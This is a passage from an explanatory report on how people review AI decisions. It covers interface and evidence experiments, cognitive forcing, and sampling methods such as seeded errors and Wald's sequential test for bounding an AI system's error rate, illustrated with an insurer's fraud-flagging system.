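VArify hides its answer until the researcher ticks a box to confirm that she has reviewed the evidence. She first sees a short summary of the retrieved evidence beside a graph that groups related foods and chemicals. She can expand a group to see individual links, then open a link to read the source sentence from the paper. She can also remove irrelevant evidence or correct a misidentified term, then have the system answer again.

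Lee and colleagues chose this order after watching five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for evidence that matched it. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer looked right. The tables also made omissions easy to miss. When a user asked about spinach and gout, the system failed to recognise spinach as a food to look up, and the only sign was a missing row in the table.

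Six food scientists then used VArify. One of them doubted a link indicating that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. She opened the source and found that researchers had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment. Neither the summary nor the graph showed this, so in this case she needed the single source sentence. She also noticed that the system had found surprisingly little evidence about heart disease, and discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. This error was easier to suspect from the overview, which showed how little evidence there was.

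These examples show how moving between an overview and single items can expose errors, but not how often it does. In this second study, Lee and colleagues planted no errors, had no comparison group, and did not measure accuracy or time. They don't claim that VArify improves verification. Two participants sometimes overlooked the box that revealed the answer, and one of them found the delay confusing. The box is also a weak form of cognitive forcing, since a busy reviewer can tick it without reading.

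VArify's users also relied on knowing what to expect. Lee and colleagues point out that if the system fails to retrieve a relevant fact, a user who doesn't already know that fact has no sign that it is missing.

### Order effects

When an interface shows items in sequence, their order can affect how much influence each one has. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) distinguishes a primacy effect, in which earlier information has too much influence, from a recency effect, in which later information does. A convincing first step would make a reviewer less critical of the rest under the primacy effect, while under the recency effect a neat final step would make her forget an earlier doubt.

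AI-written summaries seem to be more influential when they come first. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products after seeing an AI summary and reviews by other users. The summary influenced their ratings more when they saw it before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The participants were giving opinions about products, so the experiment doesn't show that an early summary makes people miss errors. But it still raises a concern about VArify, which begins with a summary written by a language model. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that researchers who trust the summary may inspect the graph less closely and so miss whatever the summary omits or distorts.

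People may also assume that items are ranked by importance when they are not. The students who used the tables of evidence took a row's position as a sign of its relevance, but the software had sorted the rows by type of relationship because it had no reliable measure of importance.

The order in which reviewers see whole cases can matter too. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* describes a 2021 experiment in which people who saw the AI behave correctly at the start formed a more accurate idea of how it worked, but also relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Those who saw its errors early underestimated it. A claims handler who finds that the AI's first twenty flags are correct may therefore be more likely to miss a later error.

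But order effects don't appear in every experiment. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of AI advice in clinical imaging, began with the hypothesis that information influences people more when they see it early, yet it cites an earlier experiment that found neither this effect nor any difference in performance between the orders tested. It also notes that most such research uses crowd workers, whereas experts may have ingrained ways of making decisions. A radiologist who always examines the image before reading anything else may be less affected by what the software shows first.

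## Do examples and evidence make reviewers more accurate?

Reviewers' overall accuracy can rise even while they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, as in the invented insurance figures near the beginning. An experiment on supporting items therefore has to report results separately for the AI's right and wrong decisions, as several recent ones do.

### Evidence one click away

An experiment on fact-checking came close to item-by-item review. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 people online and gave each person eight claims that an AI had judged true or false. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as building it had taken. The screen showed the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two closed boxes that people could click to read documents the AI had used, one in each box. The AI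 had judged half of the claims incorrectly.

A third of the participants also read an explanation of the verdict. Another third read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which pointed out passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The rest saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

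| | Opened every document | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants said the documents informed 68% of their decisions, the explanation 52%, the AI's verdict 41% and their own knowledge 20%.

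Explanations made people read less. Warren and colleagues think people often found the explanation sufficient, either alone or with one document. A claims handler with a fluent summary of the police report would probably also be less likely to open the report. In this experiment, reading less did not visibly worsen people's decisions, since the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right or wrong verdicts. In each group, people used a right verdict or declined a wrong one between 68% and 70% of the time.

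All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, but it is impossible to tell how much the documents contributed because every participant could open them. The experiment also has no ordinary measure of accuracy, because a participant who chose "do more research" over a wrong verdict may have recognised the error or may just have been unsure.

In the first pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, which would have measured accuracy, but people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question and added the time limit. An employer, however, might be happy with a reviewer who ignores the AI and works out the answer from the documents. The wording of the final question may affect whether reviewers judge the case or the AI system.

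Participants were almost as confident when the AI was wrong (about 5.7 on a seven-point scale) as when it was right (about 5.8). Explanations did not significantly change this.

The researchers also removed the documents' source names so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of reliability, most often statistics. One said they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although they had no way to tell which sources were respectable. A system that chose documents for their persuasiveness could exploit this reliance on statistics.

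People read far less of the evidence when it is on another page. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened at least one of the linked sources for a language model's answers only 22–28% of the time. Overreliance was still lower when answers had sources. The presence of a credible source may have had more effect than its contents.

Several differences could explain the gap. Warren's participants did not have to leave the screen, their explanations referred to the documents, and fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering general questions. Seriousness can't be the whole explanation, because people in another study opened only about 7% of links for health questions. Convenience is the easiest difference to change. For example, an insurer can show the renewal letter in a panel beside the fraud flag instead of linking to the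 archive.

### Similar cases, with and without their outcomes

Older experiments gave mixed results on whether similar past cases help. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the better results. In the study, 26 people thought aloud as they made predictions with an AI. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

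Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with the AI's prediction. For eight of the cases, the screen also showed how much each fact or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. The AI was right about 10 of the 16 cases. The paper's counts give these accuracy figures:

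| | Income, AI right | Income, AI wrong | Profession, AI right | Profession, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73% | 41% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and contributions | 86% | 18% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and similar people | 91% | 38% | 85% | 49% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, showing the contributions lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while showing similar people barely changed it. Seeing similar people therefore did not help participants catch more errors than they would have caught alone, but it let them benefit from the AI's right answers without being misled more often by its wrong ones, which few designs in this area achieve.

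Most of the credit seems to belong to the AI's record on the similar people. If the AI had been wrong about both of them, participants were very likely to notice that it was wrong about the present case too:

| AI's record on the two similar people | Participants who reached the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong about both | 20 of 23 |
| Wrong about one | 5 of 22 |
| Right about both | 9 of 33 |

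The warning was also unusually reliable, because the AI was never wrong about both similar people in a case it got right. In the other rows, most participants did not correct the error.

Some participants learned something about the case itself. One rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both similar biographies, which belonged to professors. By contrast, one participant complained that the highlighted words in the other version made them "think less".

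Chen and colleagues describe their figures as exploratory, and most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning. The warning may also be rare in practice, because a model that has nearly memorised its training data will seldom be wrong about a training example. An insurer would therefore have to show past claims that the model was not trained on.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested similar cases without that information. Their 274 participants identified the bird species in 12 photographs and had a reference picture of each species. They named the bird, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. Some participants saw the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, some saw the two training photographs that it treated as most similar,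 and some saw similar photographs with the influential parts highlighted. The similar photographs had no labels.

| | Started wrong, switched to right advice | Started right, resisted wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41% | 89% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted parts | 33% | 84% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50% | 73% | 63.4% |

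Similar photographs made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People accepted wrong advice more often than with no explanation, and the difference was statistically significant. They also accepted right advice significantly more often than with highlighted parts, but the paper does not report a significant gain over no explanation. Final accuracy was about the same for all four screens, so it would not have revealed these differences on its own.

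In a second task, participants tried to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, they guessed it about 34 percentage points more often with good similar photographs than with good highlights. The photographs apparently also made the wrong suggestion easier to believe. Knowledge of birds may not protect people from this. Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more easily misled than others when convincing examples accompanied a wrong suggestion.

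The missing labels could explain why these results are worse than Chen's. If the network confuses two species, the nearest training photographs will look like the bird being reviewed, and without labels nothing in them shows that the network has made a mistake. Casolin and colleagues left the labels out so that the photographs would carry about the same information as the highlights. The heartbeat interface described earlier also showed labels, and there neighbours reduced agreement with wrong predictions. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them compared the same examples with and without outcomes. Until somebody does, an insurer would be wise to show what the system predicted for each past claim and how the claim turned out.

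### When two assessments agree

Supporting items can also be partial decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half the participants also saw the two partial verdicts, and half received written explanations of whatever verdicts they saw. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

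| | Accepted right verdicts | Rejected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Combined and partial verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations significantly increased acceptance of right verdicts, with no clear change in rejection of wrong ones. Weighting the two changes by how often the AI was right gives the effect on accuracy:

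$$0.75 \times 4.7 - 0.25 \times 2.3 \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

All of that gain came from people accepting more correct verdicts. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, because the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect verdicts.

Partial verdicts had a similar effect on right verdicts, but they also significantly reduced the rejection of wrong ones. The signal detection measures introduced earlier, with acceptance counted as a yes, show that partial verdicts made people more willing to accept verdicts but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, $d'$, was 0.31 without partial verdicts and 0.30 with them, while $c$, which measures how much evidence people demand before they accept, fell from −0.36 to −0.51.

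On cars where the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong verdicts from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them made practically no difference on cars where they conflicted.

Participants apparently treated agreement between the two partial verdicts as confirmation, although in this experiment it did not predict whether the combined verdict was right. The same model had produced both, so it could easily make the same mistake twice.

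In a real system, agreement between the parts may well indicate that the whole is right, so trusting it may be less of a mistake than it was in this study. Participants also never found out whether they had been correct, so they could not learn how reliable agreement was. The analysis of errors covers only eight wrong verdicts of each kind, although many people judged each one.

The reason people ignored conflicts between partial verdicts is less obvious. The screen did not explain what a conflict meant, and each written explanation covered only its own verdict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and telling people how reliable the system is in such cases. This would help only if conflicts predict errors.

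They also suggest that both displays failed to improve error detection because they described how the AI had reached its verdict without adding evidence about the car. On this view, the renewal letter should help the claims handler more than an account of how the system weighed the rise in cover. The fact-checking experiment supplied evidence of that kind, but it had no comparison group that could show whether the evidence helped.

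### Deciding before seeing the answer

Good evidence is of little use to a reviewer who has already decided to defer to the system. Psychologists often distinguish quick, habitual judgement from slower analysis, and some researchers attribute overreliance to quick judgement. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt this quick judgement. The interface can make the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the system's answer, wait before seeing the system's answer, or ask to see it.

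Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. The result was important because in most earlier attempts, researchers had only added explanations and hoped that people would think about them. But Chen and colleagues note in their summary of the experiment that the extra effort made the experience worse for users.

People who record an answer first may still abandon it after seeing the AI's advice. In the loan experiment described earlier, every participant decided before seeing the advice, but those who used the GPT-4 chat resisted wrong advice only 11% of the time when their first answer was right. Casolin's participants also answered first, and they resisted 73% to 89% of the time. The tasks were different, but a gap this large suggests that what reviewers see after answering matters a great deal.

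Cognitive forcing might also make reviewers more likely to reject correct AI advice. Chen and colleagues had participants judge all 16 cases before any AI advice appeared, partly because people might be less willing to follow the AI if they had stated an opinion immediately beforehand. If so, cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and its effect on accuracy would then depend on how often the system was wrong.

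Doctors tried cognitive forcing to reduce diagnostic errors before designers of AI interfaces borrowed it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors that clinicians and language models share, cites a 2014 trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing did not reduce these errors.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt. In this trial, 48 physicians used an AI to help them interpret heart sounds. As the AI became steadily less reliable, the physicians' diagnoses got worse, even when they had to classify the sounds themselves first, and even when they were more accurate than the AI.

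The results suggest that the AI's answers kept influencing physicians after those answers had become worse than the physicians' own. If the recordings were equally difficult throughout, a physician who ignored the AI would do as well at the end as at the beginning. A physician who followed the AI only when she had good reason to would benefit less as it got worse, but she should still do at least as well as she would without it.

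The physicians' confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. They may have sensed that something was wrong but doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. That would be a serious weakness in a reviewer, because somebody has to report a fault before anyone can fix it.

The physician trial does not directly contradict the 2021 result, because cognitive forcing might help a reviewer reject individual wrong answers and still leave her slow to notice that errors are becoming more common. A physician sees one recording at a time, but a hospital can detect a rising error rate by comparing the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that organisations need to specify what they want oversight to achieve and how it should work. The trial covered 48 physicians and one diagnostic skill, so it cannot show how often experienced reviewers would miss a slower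 decline in the AI's accuracy.

### What 106 experiments found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. Mishra and colleagues report that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The experiments covered many kinds of help, so the average doesn't show how well examples or evidence in particular work. The standard is also demanding, because AI advice can make people more accurate than they were alone and still leave them less accurate than the AI.

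Another meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite used the easier standard. It found that people performed better with AI assistance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions brought no further improvement. The datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled also showed a small overall gain from advice.

The accuracy formula from the beginning explains why reviewers find it so hard to beat a good system. If rejecting a wrong decision produces the right one, reviewers improve on the system only when the errors they fix (on the left, in the same symbols) outnumber the ones they introduce (on the right):

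$$(1-p)\,d > p\,u.$$

In the used-car experiment, even the group with both explanations and partial verdicts was less accurate than the AI alone. Its members were right 66.9% of the time, while accepting every AI verdict would have scored 75%. They corrected the AI in 8.9% of all decisions and wrongly overruled it in 17.0%.

Chen's participants were right about 71% of the time on both tasks when they saw examples of similar people, compared with 62.5% for the AI and about 60% for people alone. But the researchers had deliberately included extra AI errors to study how people responded to them. On ordinary test data, the AI was right 80.8% of the time about income and 75.4% about professions. If participants had accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates on ordinary cases, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, practically the same as the AI.

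On the income task, participants may have struggled to catch the AI's errors partly because they tended to fail on the same cases. Working alone, they were right on 73% of the cases the AI got right but only 41% of those it got wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that such overlap determines whether a clinician and a language model can usefully check each other. A second reader adds little safety if both miss the same things for the same reasons. Showing similar cases can reduce the overlap a little. When participants and the AI had both been wrong at first, participants shown similar people reached the right answer 29% of the time on income and 21% on professions, compared with 4% and 9% for those shown contributions.

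As systems become more accurate, reviewers must be much better at telling wrong decisions from right ones. If a system is right 90% of the time and all errors are equally bad, reviewers must be nine times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one just to match the system's accuracy. Chen's participants, who saw similar people and their true incomes on the screen, were about four times as likely.

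## How many cases must be checked before a behaviour is validated?

An insurer that wants to stop reviewing every claim needs to know how often its fraud system is wrong. It can check a random sample of claims and calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible given the results. The insurer can't prove that the system is never wrong, so in this section a behaviour counts as validated once that rate is below a limit the insurer chose beforehand.

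### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check $n$ randomly drawn claims and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is $e$, the chance that all $n$ decisions are right is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of $1-e$ is about $-e$ when $e$ is small.

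In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and use it to plan such trials. For example, up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If none of seven patients given an added treatment loses any hearing, that is enough to conclude, with 90% confidence, that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. However, seven patients are too few to rule out a moderately common side effect.

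| Claims checked, no errors found | Upper limit on error rate | Rough rule, 3/n | Upper limit if reviewers catch 65% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The total number of claims hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 300 with no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 1%, whether the insurer handles 20,000 claims a year or 20 million. One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

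### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

The table needs its last column because reviewers can find no errors in a sample that contains some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

With a detection rate of $d$, each claim has a chance of $d \times e$ of producing a recorded error. The formula then limits $d \times e$ instead of $e$, so

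$$e = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{d}.$$

For 300 claims and a detection rate of 65%, the limit is 0.99% divided by 0.65, or about 1.5%. If the detection rate were only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's study, the limit would be 7.3%.

The insurer can estimate $d$ in several ways. A senior investigator can spend an hour on each of a few hundred claims that reviewers have already passed. Later events, such as a successful appeal, also expose some errors, but only when somebody complains. Two reviewers can also check the same claims separately. If one finds 15 errors and the other finds 10 of those 15, the second reviewer's estimated detection rate is about 67%. That estimate is too high if some errors are so hard to spot that both reviewers miss them.

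### Rare errors are easier to miss

A detection rate measured when errors are common may not hold when they are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in people who search images. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

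Professionals are affected too, and their targets are often much rarer. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People who seldom see a target demand more evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real targets. They decide faster that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. A claims handler reads files instead of scanning X-rays, so the effect may be larger or smaller for her. If her miss rate rose from 10% to 40% as the system improved, the limit from 300 clean claims would rise from 1.1% to 1.7%.

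### Planting known errors

Airports measure how well screeners detect threats on the job with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. After the screener clears or reports the bag, the software shows her that the weapon was inserted. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see more threats than real passengers bring.

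Such a planted mistake is called a seeded error, and the insurer could plant its own using claims whose correct outcome it already knows. If it seeds one claim in 50, it will have 100 seeded errors after 5,000 claims. If reviewers catch 65 of them, the estimated detection rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 74%. At a detection rate of 55%, the limit from 300 clean claims is 1.8% instead of 1.5%.

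The seeded errors have to resemble the system's real ones. The easiest errors to invent are obvious ones, which would make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. Real errors that were discovered later are a better source, although they leave out the kinds that nobody has discovered. The insurer also has to intercept each seeded claim after the verdict so that no customer gets a letter about it.

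It is less clear that seeded errors keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. An insurer can therefore rely on seeded errors to measure attention, but has less reason to be confident that one seed in 50 will improve it.

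### Stopping when the results look good

The limits above also assume that the insurer fixed the sample size in advance. Suppose it wants to show that the error rate is below 1%, which takes 299 claims without an error, but its reviewers find one. The manager looks up how many claims would support the same limit with one error, which is 473, and tells them to continue. If they find a second error, he extends the sample to 628.

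Each of these samples would be sound if he had planned it from the start. But if the true error rate is exactly 1%, the chance of wrongly declaring it lower is 5% at the first stage, 7.6% after one extension and 9.3% after two. More extensions would raise it further, because each adds another chance of getting a low error count by luck. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every new case, and never has to stop, is certain to get a false positive eventually.

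The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two possible error rates and updates a running score after every case. To choose between 1% and 5%, the score after $k$ clean claims and $m$ errors is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.01}{0.05}\right)^{m}.$$

A clean claim is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the score by about 1.042. An error is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it divides the score by 5. With a 5% risk of a mistake in each direction, the insurer accepts the lower rate when the score reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the higher rate when it falls to 1/19. Between these values, it keeps checking. If no errors turn up, it can stop when

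$$k \ge \frac{\ln 19}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} = \frac{2.944}{0.0412} = 71.4,$$

which means after 72 clean claims. One error sets the reviewers back by about 39 clean claims, so with a single error they need 112 claims in total. Two errors among the first eight claims are enough to accept the higher rate.

Under the earlier formula, 59 clean claims, rather than 72, are enough to put the upper limit at 5%. But a plan that allows no errors in 59 claims would fail a system with a 1% error rate 45% of the time. A fixed sample that keeps both risks at 5% needs 181 claims and allows up to four errors. Wald's test needs about 107 claims on average if the true error rate is 1% and about 64 if it is 5%.

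Wald's thresholds are close approximations. Requiring a score of 20 instead of 19, which takes 73 clean claims, guarantees that the risk of wrongly accepting the lower rate is at most 5%, however often the manager checks the score. The test can take much longer if the true rate lies between the two rates being compared. At about 2.5%, the score tends neither up nor down, and either verdict is possible. The test also takes longer if reviewers miss errors. If they catch 65% of them, the recorded rates to compare are 0.65% and 3.25%, and the number of clean claims needed for a score of 19 rises from 72 to 112.

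### Cases that the system chooses

All of these calculations need a random sample. Flagged claims aren't a random sample, because they leave out every claim the system let through. The problem resembles selective evidence within a single case, except that here the system selects whole cases.

Many organisations send reviewers the cases in which the system has least confidence. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Suppose a system processes 10,000 claims and makes 120 errors on the 1,000 low-confidence cases and 180 on the other 9,000. Its overall error rate is 3%, but a reviewer who checks only the low-confidence cases will find a rate of 12% and miss 60% of the errors. High-confidence errors can also be the most systematic, like the wrong flags on rises at renewal.

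The insurer can still concentrate on doubtful claims if it gives every claim a known chance of review and weights the results accordingly. It could check all 1,000 unsure claims and a random 300 of the 9,000 confident ones. If reviewers find 120 errors in the first group and 6 in the second, each of the 6 stands for 30, and the estimate is

$$\frac{120 + 6\times 30}{10{,}000} = 3\%.$$

The simple limit of 3/n doesn't apply to a weighted sample, but newer methods provide limits that do. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses cheap AI judges to score every case and sends a random selection to human reviewers, within a fixed budget. *CELEUS* (2026) selects the most informative cases for evaluation. Both give limits that remain valid even if someone monitors the results continuously and stops at any point.

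### Searching for suspicious groups

A random sample is a poor way to find a small group of cases with a high error rate. If the system is wrong on 28% of the claims in a group that makes up 1% of all claims, a sample of 300 will contain about three claims from that group and has a 43% chance of including none of the group's errors.

Tools that look for such groups directly can do better. In *AttributionScanner*, Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024) grouped images by the features a neural network detected in them and the parts it relied on. They tested this on a classifier that identified grey hair in photographs of people with 98.03% accuracy. In one of the 50 groups, accuracy was only 72.41% because the classifier was using the background. The tool also exposed groups in which the classifier was usually right but relied on the mouth instead of the hair, a problem that can't be detected from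 an error rate. Ten machine-learning experts tried the tool and liked it, but the trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many more problems the tool helped them find.

An older tool, Rivelo, groups cases by the facts that determined the prediction. In *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations*, Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues (2017) used it on a classifier that sorted online reviews of doctors into positive and negative. For each review, Rivelo looked for a small set of words whose removal would change the prediction. One was "Dr.", which pointed to a positive review. The researchers read the reviews and found that happy patients tended to name their doctor, while unhappy ones wrote "the doctor". The classifier therefore misclassified a review that called "Dr." very nice but the staff rude. The researchers did not test Rivelo with users.

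These searches can't provide an overall error rate, because they deliberately target cases where errors are likely. They also produce false leads. If a system's error rate is 5% everywhere and the software splits 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20, about four groups will contain three or more errors by chance. An insurer that finds a bad group should check new claims of the same kind before acting.

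Zhou, Vossler and colleagues offer a way to draw firm conclusions from a search. They note that developers often test a system on just 10 to 50 hand-picked cases. These cannot measure average accuracy, but they can test the claim that the system reaches a chosen accuracy in every sizeable group. The method uses a running score, like Wald's, that rises with each error in the groups the auditor suspects.

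An automatic auditor was tested on a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of fact. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a simulation on science questions, an auditor told in advance where the fault lay could prove it existed with 15 to 25 cases.

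Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Less capable auditors often passed faulty systems because they never found the fault. The insurer therefore needs a random sample to put an upper bound on the overall error rate, and a search to find where the errors cluster.

### How lawyers check the documents they discard

Lawyers have used this kind of sampling for years. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents and may have millions to sort through. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers repeat this until they decide to stop. Nobody reads most of the lowest-ranked documents.

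In 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination case in New York, produced an influential early ruling in favour of the method. The defendant had about three million emails and planned seven rounds of training, followed by a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. That number comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points with 95% confidence.

Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in the discard pile the elusion rate. Suppose that the software has discarded 900,000 documents and that lawyers have found 30,000 relevant ones among the rest. They sample 2,400 discarded documents and find 24 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. That sounds excellent, but it implies about 9,000 missed documents, so the search found

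$$\frac{30{,}000}{30{,}000+9{,}000} \approx 77\%$$

of the relevant ones. Allowing for chance in the sample, the figure could be anywhere from about 69% to 84%. If the lawyers who read the sample recognised only 65% of the relevant documents in it, the estimate drops to 68%. Claims that the system didn't flag are the insurer's discard pile, and a low error rate among them can likewise hide most of the fraud.

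Lawyers also need a rule for when to stop. A common one is to stop when new batches contain hardly any relevant documents, but this can end the search too early if the software has overlooked a whole type of document. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman proposed a stricter rule. The lawyers first sample documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, then run the search without using them. They stop once the search has found all ten. A search that had found only 70% of the relevant documents would have a $0.7^{10}$ chance, or less than 3%, of having found all ten.

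### When the system changes

A limit on the error rate applies only to the version that the reviewers checked. Retraining, a reworded prompt, a new threshold or a vendor's update can all change the error rate. The insurer doesn't always have to start again, because it can run the old and new versions on the same claims and count the decisions that differ. If 2% differ, the error rate on those claims can't have risen by more than two percentage points, even if every changed decision is now wrong. An earlier limit of 1% then becomes a limit of about 3% without any new review.

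To narrow that down, reviewers need to check only the claims on which the versions disagree. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a procedure for this called SOLD. An AI judge first estimates which version is right in each case. People then label one case at a time, and running scores like Wald's determine when there is enough evidence that the update raised accuracy, lowered it or left it about the same.

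In simulations with 3,000 cases and a tolerance of five percentage points, SOLD needed between 23 and 159 human labels when the versions disagreed on 15% of cases. When the versions disagreed on every case, as they might with free text, it needed between 128 and 1,535. Both ranges depend on the assumption that the human labels are always right.

The simulations also show that relying on a judge's confidence can increase the number of labels needed. A standard method that mostly checks cases the judge is unsure about needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and in the hardest setting it needed more labels as the judge became more accurate. A very confident judge can still be wrong, and the method checks confident cases so rarely that it must allow for a large correction whenever it does check one. Choosing cases at random and using the judge only to adjust the estimate took just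 16% more labels than SOLD.

The insurer should draw a fresh sample if its developers used the old one to fix the system, since the new version may do better on those claims but no better on others. It should also replace its seeded errors, because the new version may make different mistakes. A limit can also stop being valid when the model hasn't changed. For example, if the insurer starts advising every customer to raise their cover at renewal, the system will wrongly flag more claims than it did when the reviewers checked it.

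## What happens to the reviewer's corrections?

In the opening example, the claims handler rejected the fraud flag, and the customer got his £4,800. She also noted that raising cover at renewal should not count towards a fraud flag. The system may still wrongly flag the next customer who does this, depending on what the insurer does with her note.

### Three kinds of correction

A reviewer can change the decision, change the label of a supporting item, or accept the decision but mark the reason for it as wrong.

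| Correction | Immediate effect | Possible effect after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| This claim is legitimate, not fraudulent | The customer gets paid | The model has one more example of a legitimate claim |
| That past claim was legitimate, not fraudulent | None in an ordinary network, but a nearest-neighbour vote can change at once | Every decision that the past claim influenced can shift |
| The flag is right, but the rise in cover should not count | None | The model gives the rise less weight in all claims |

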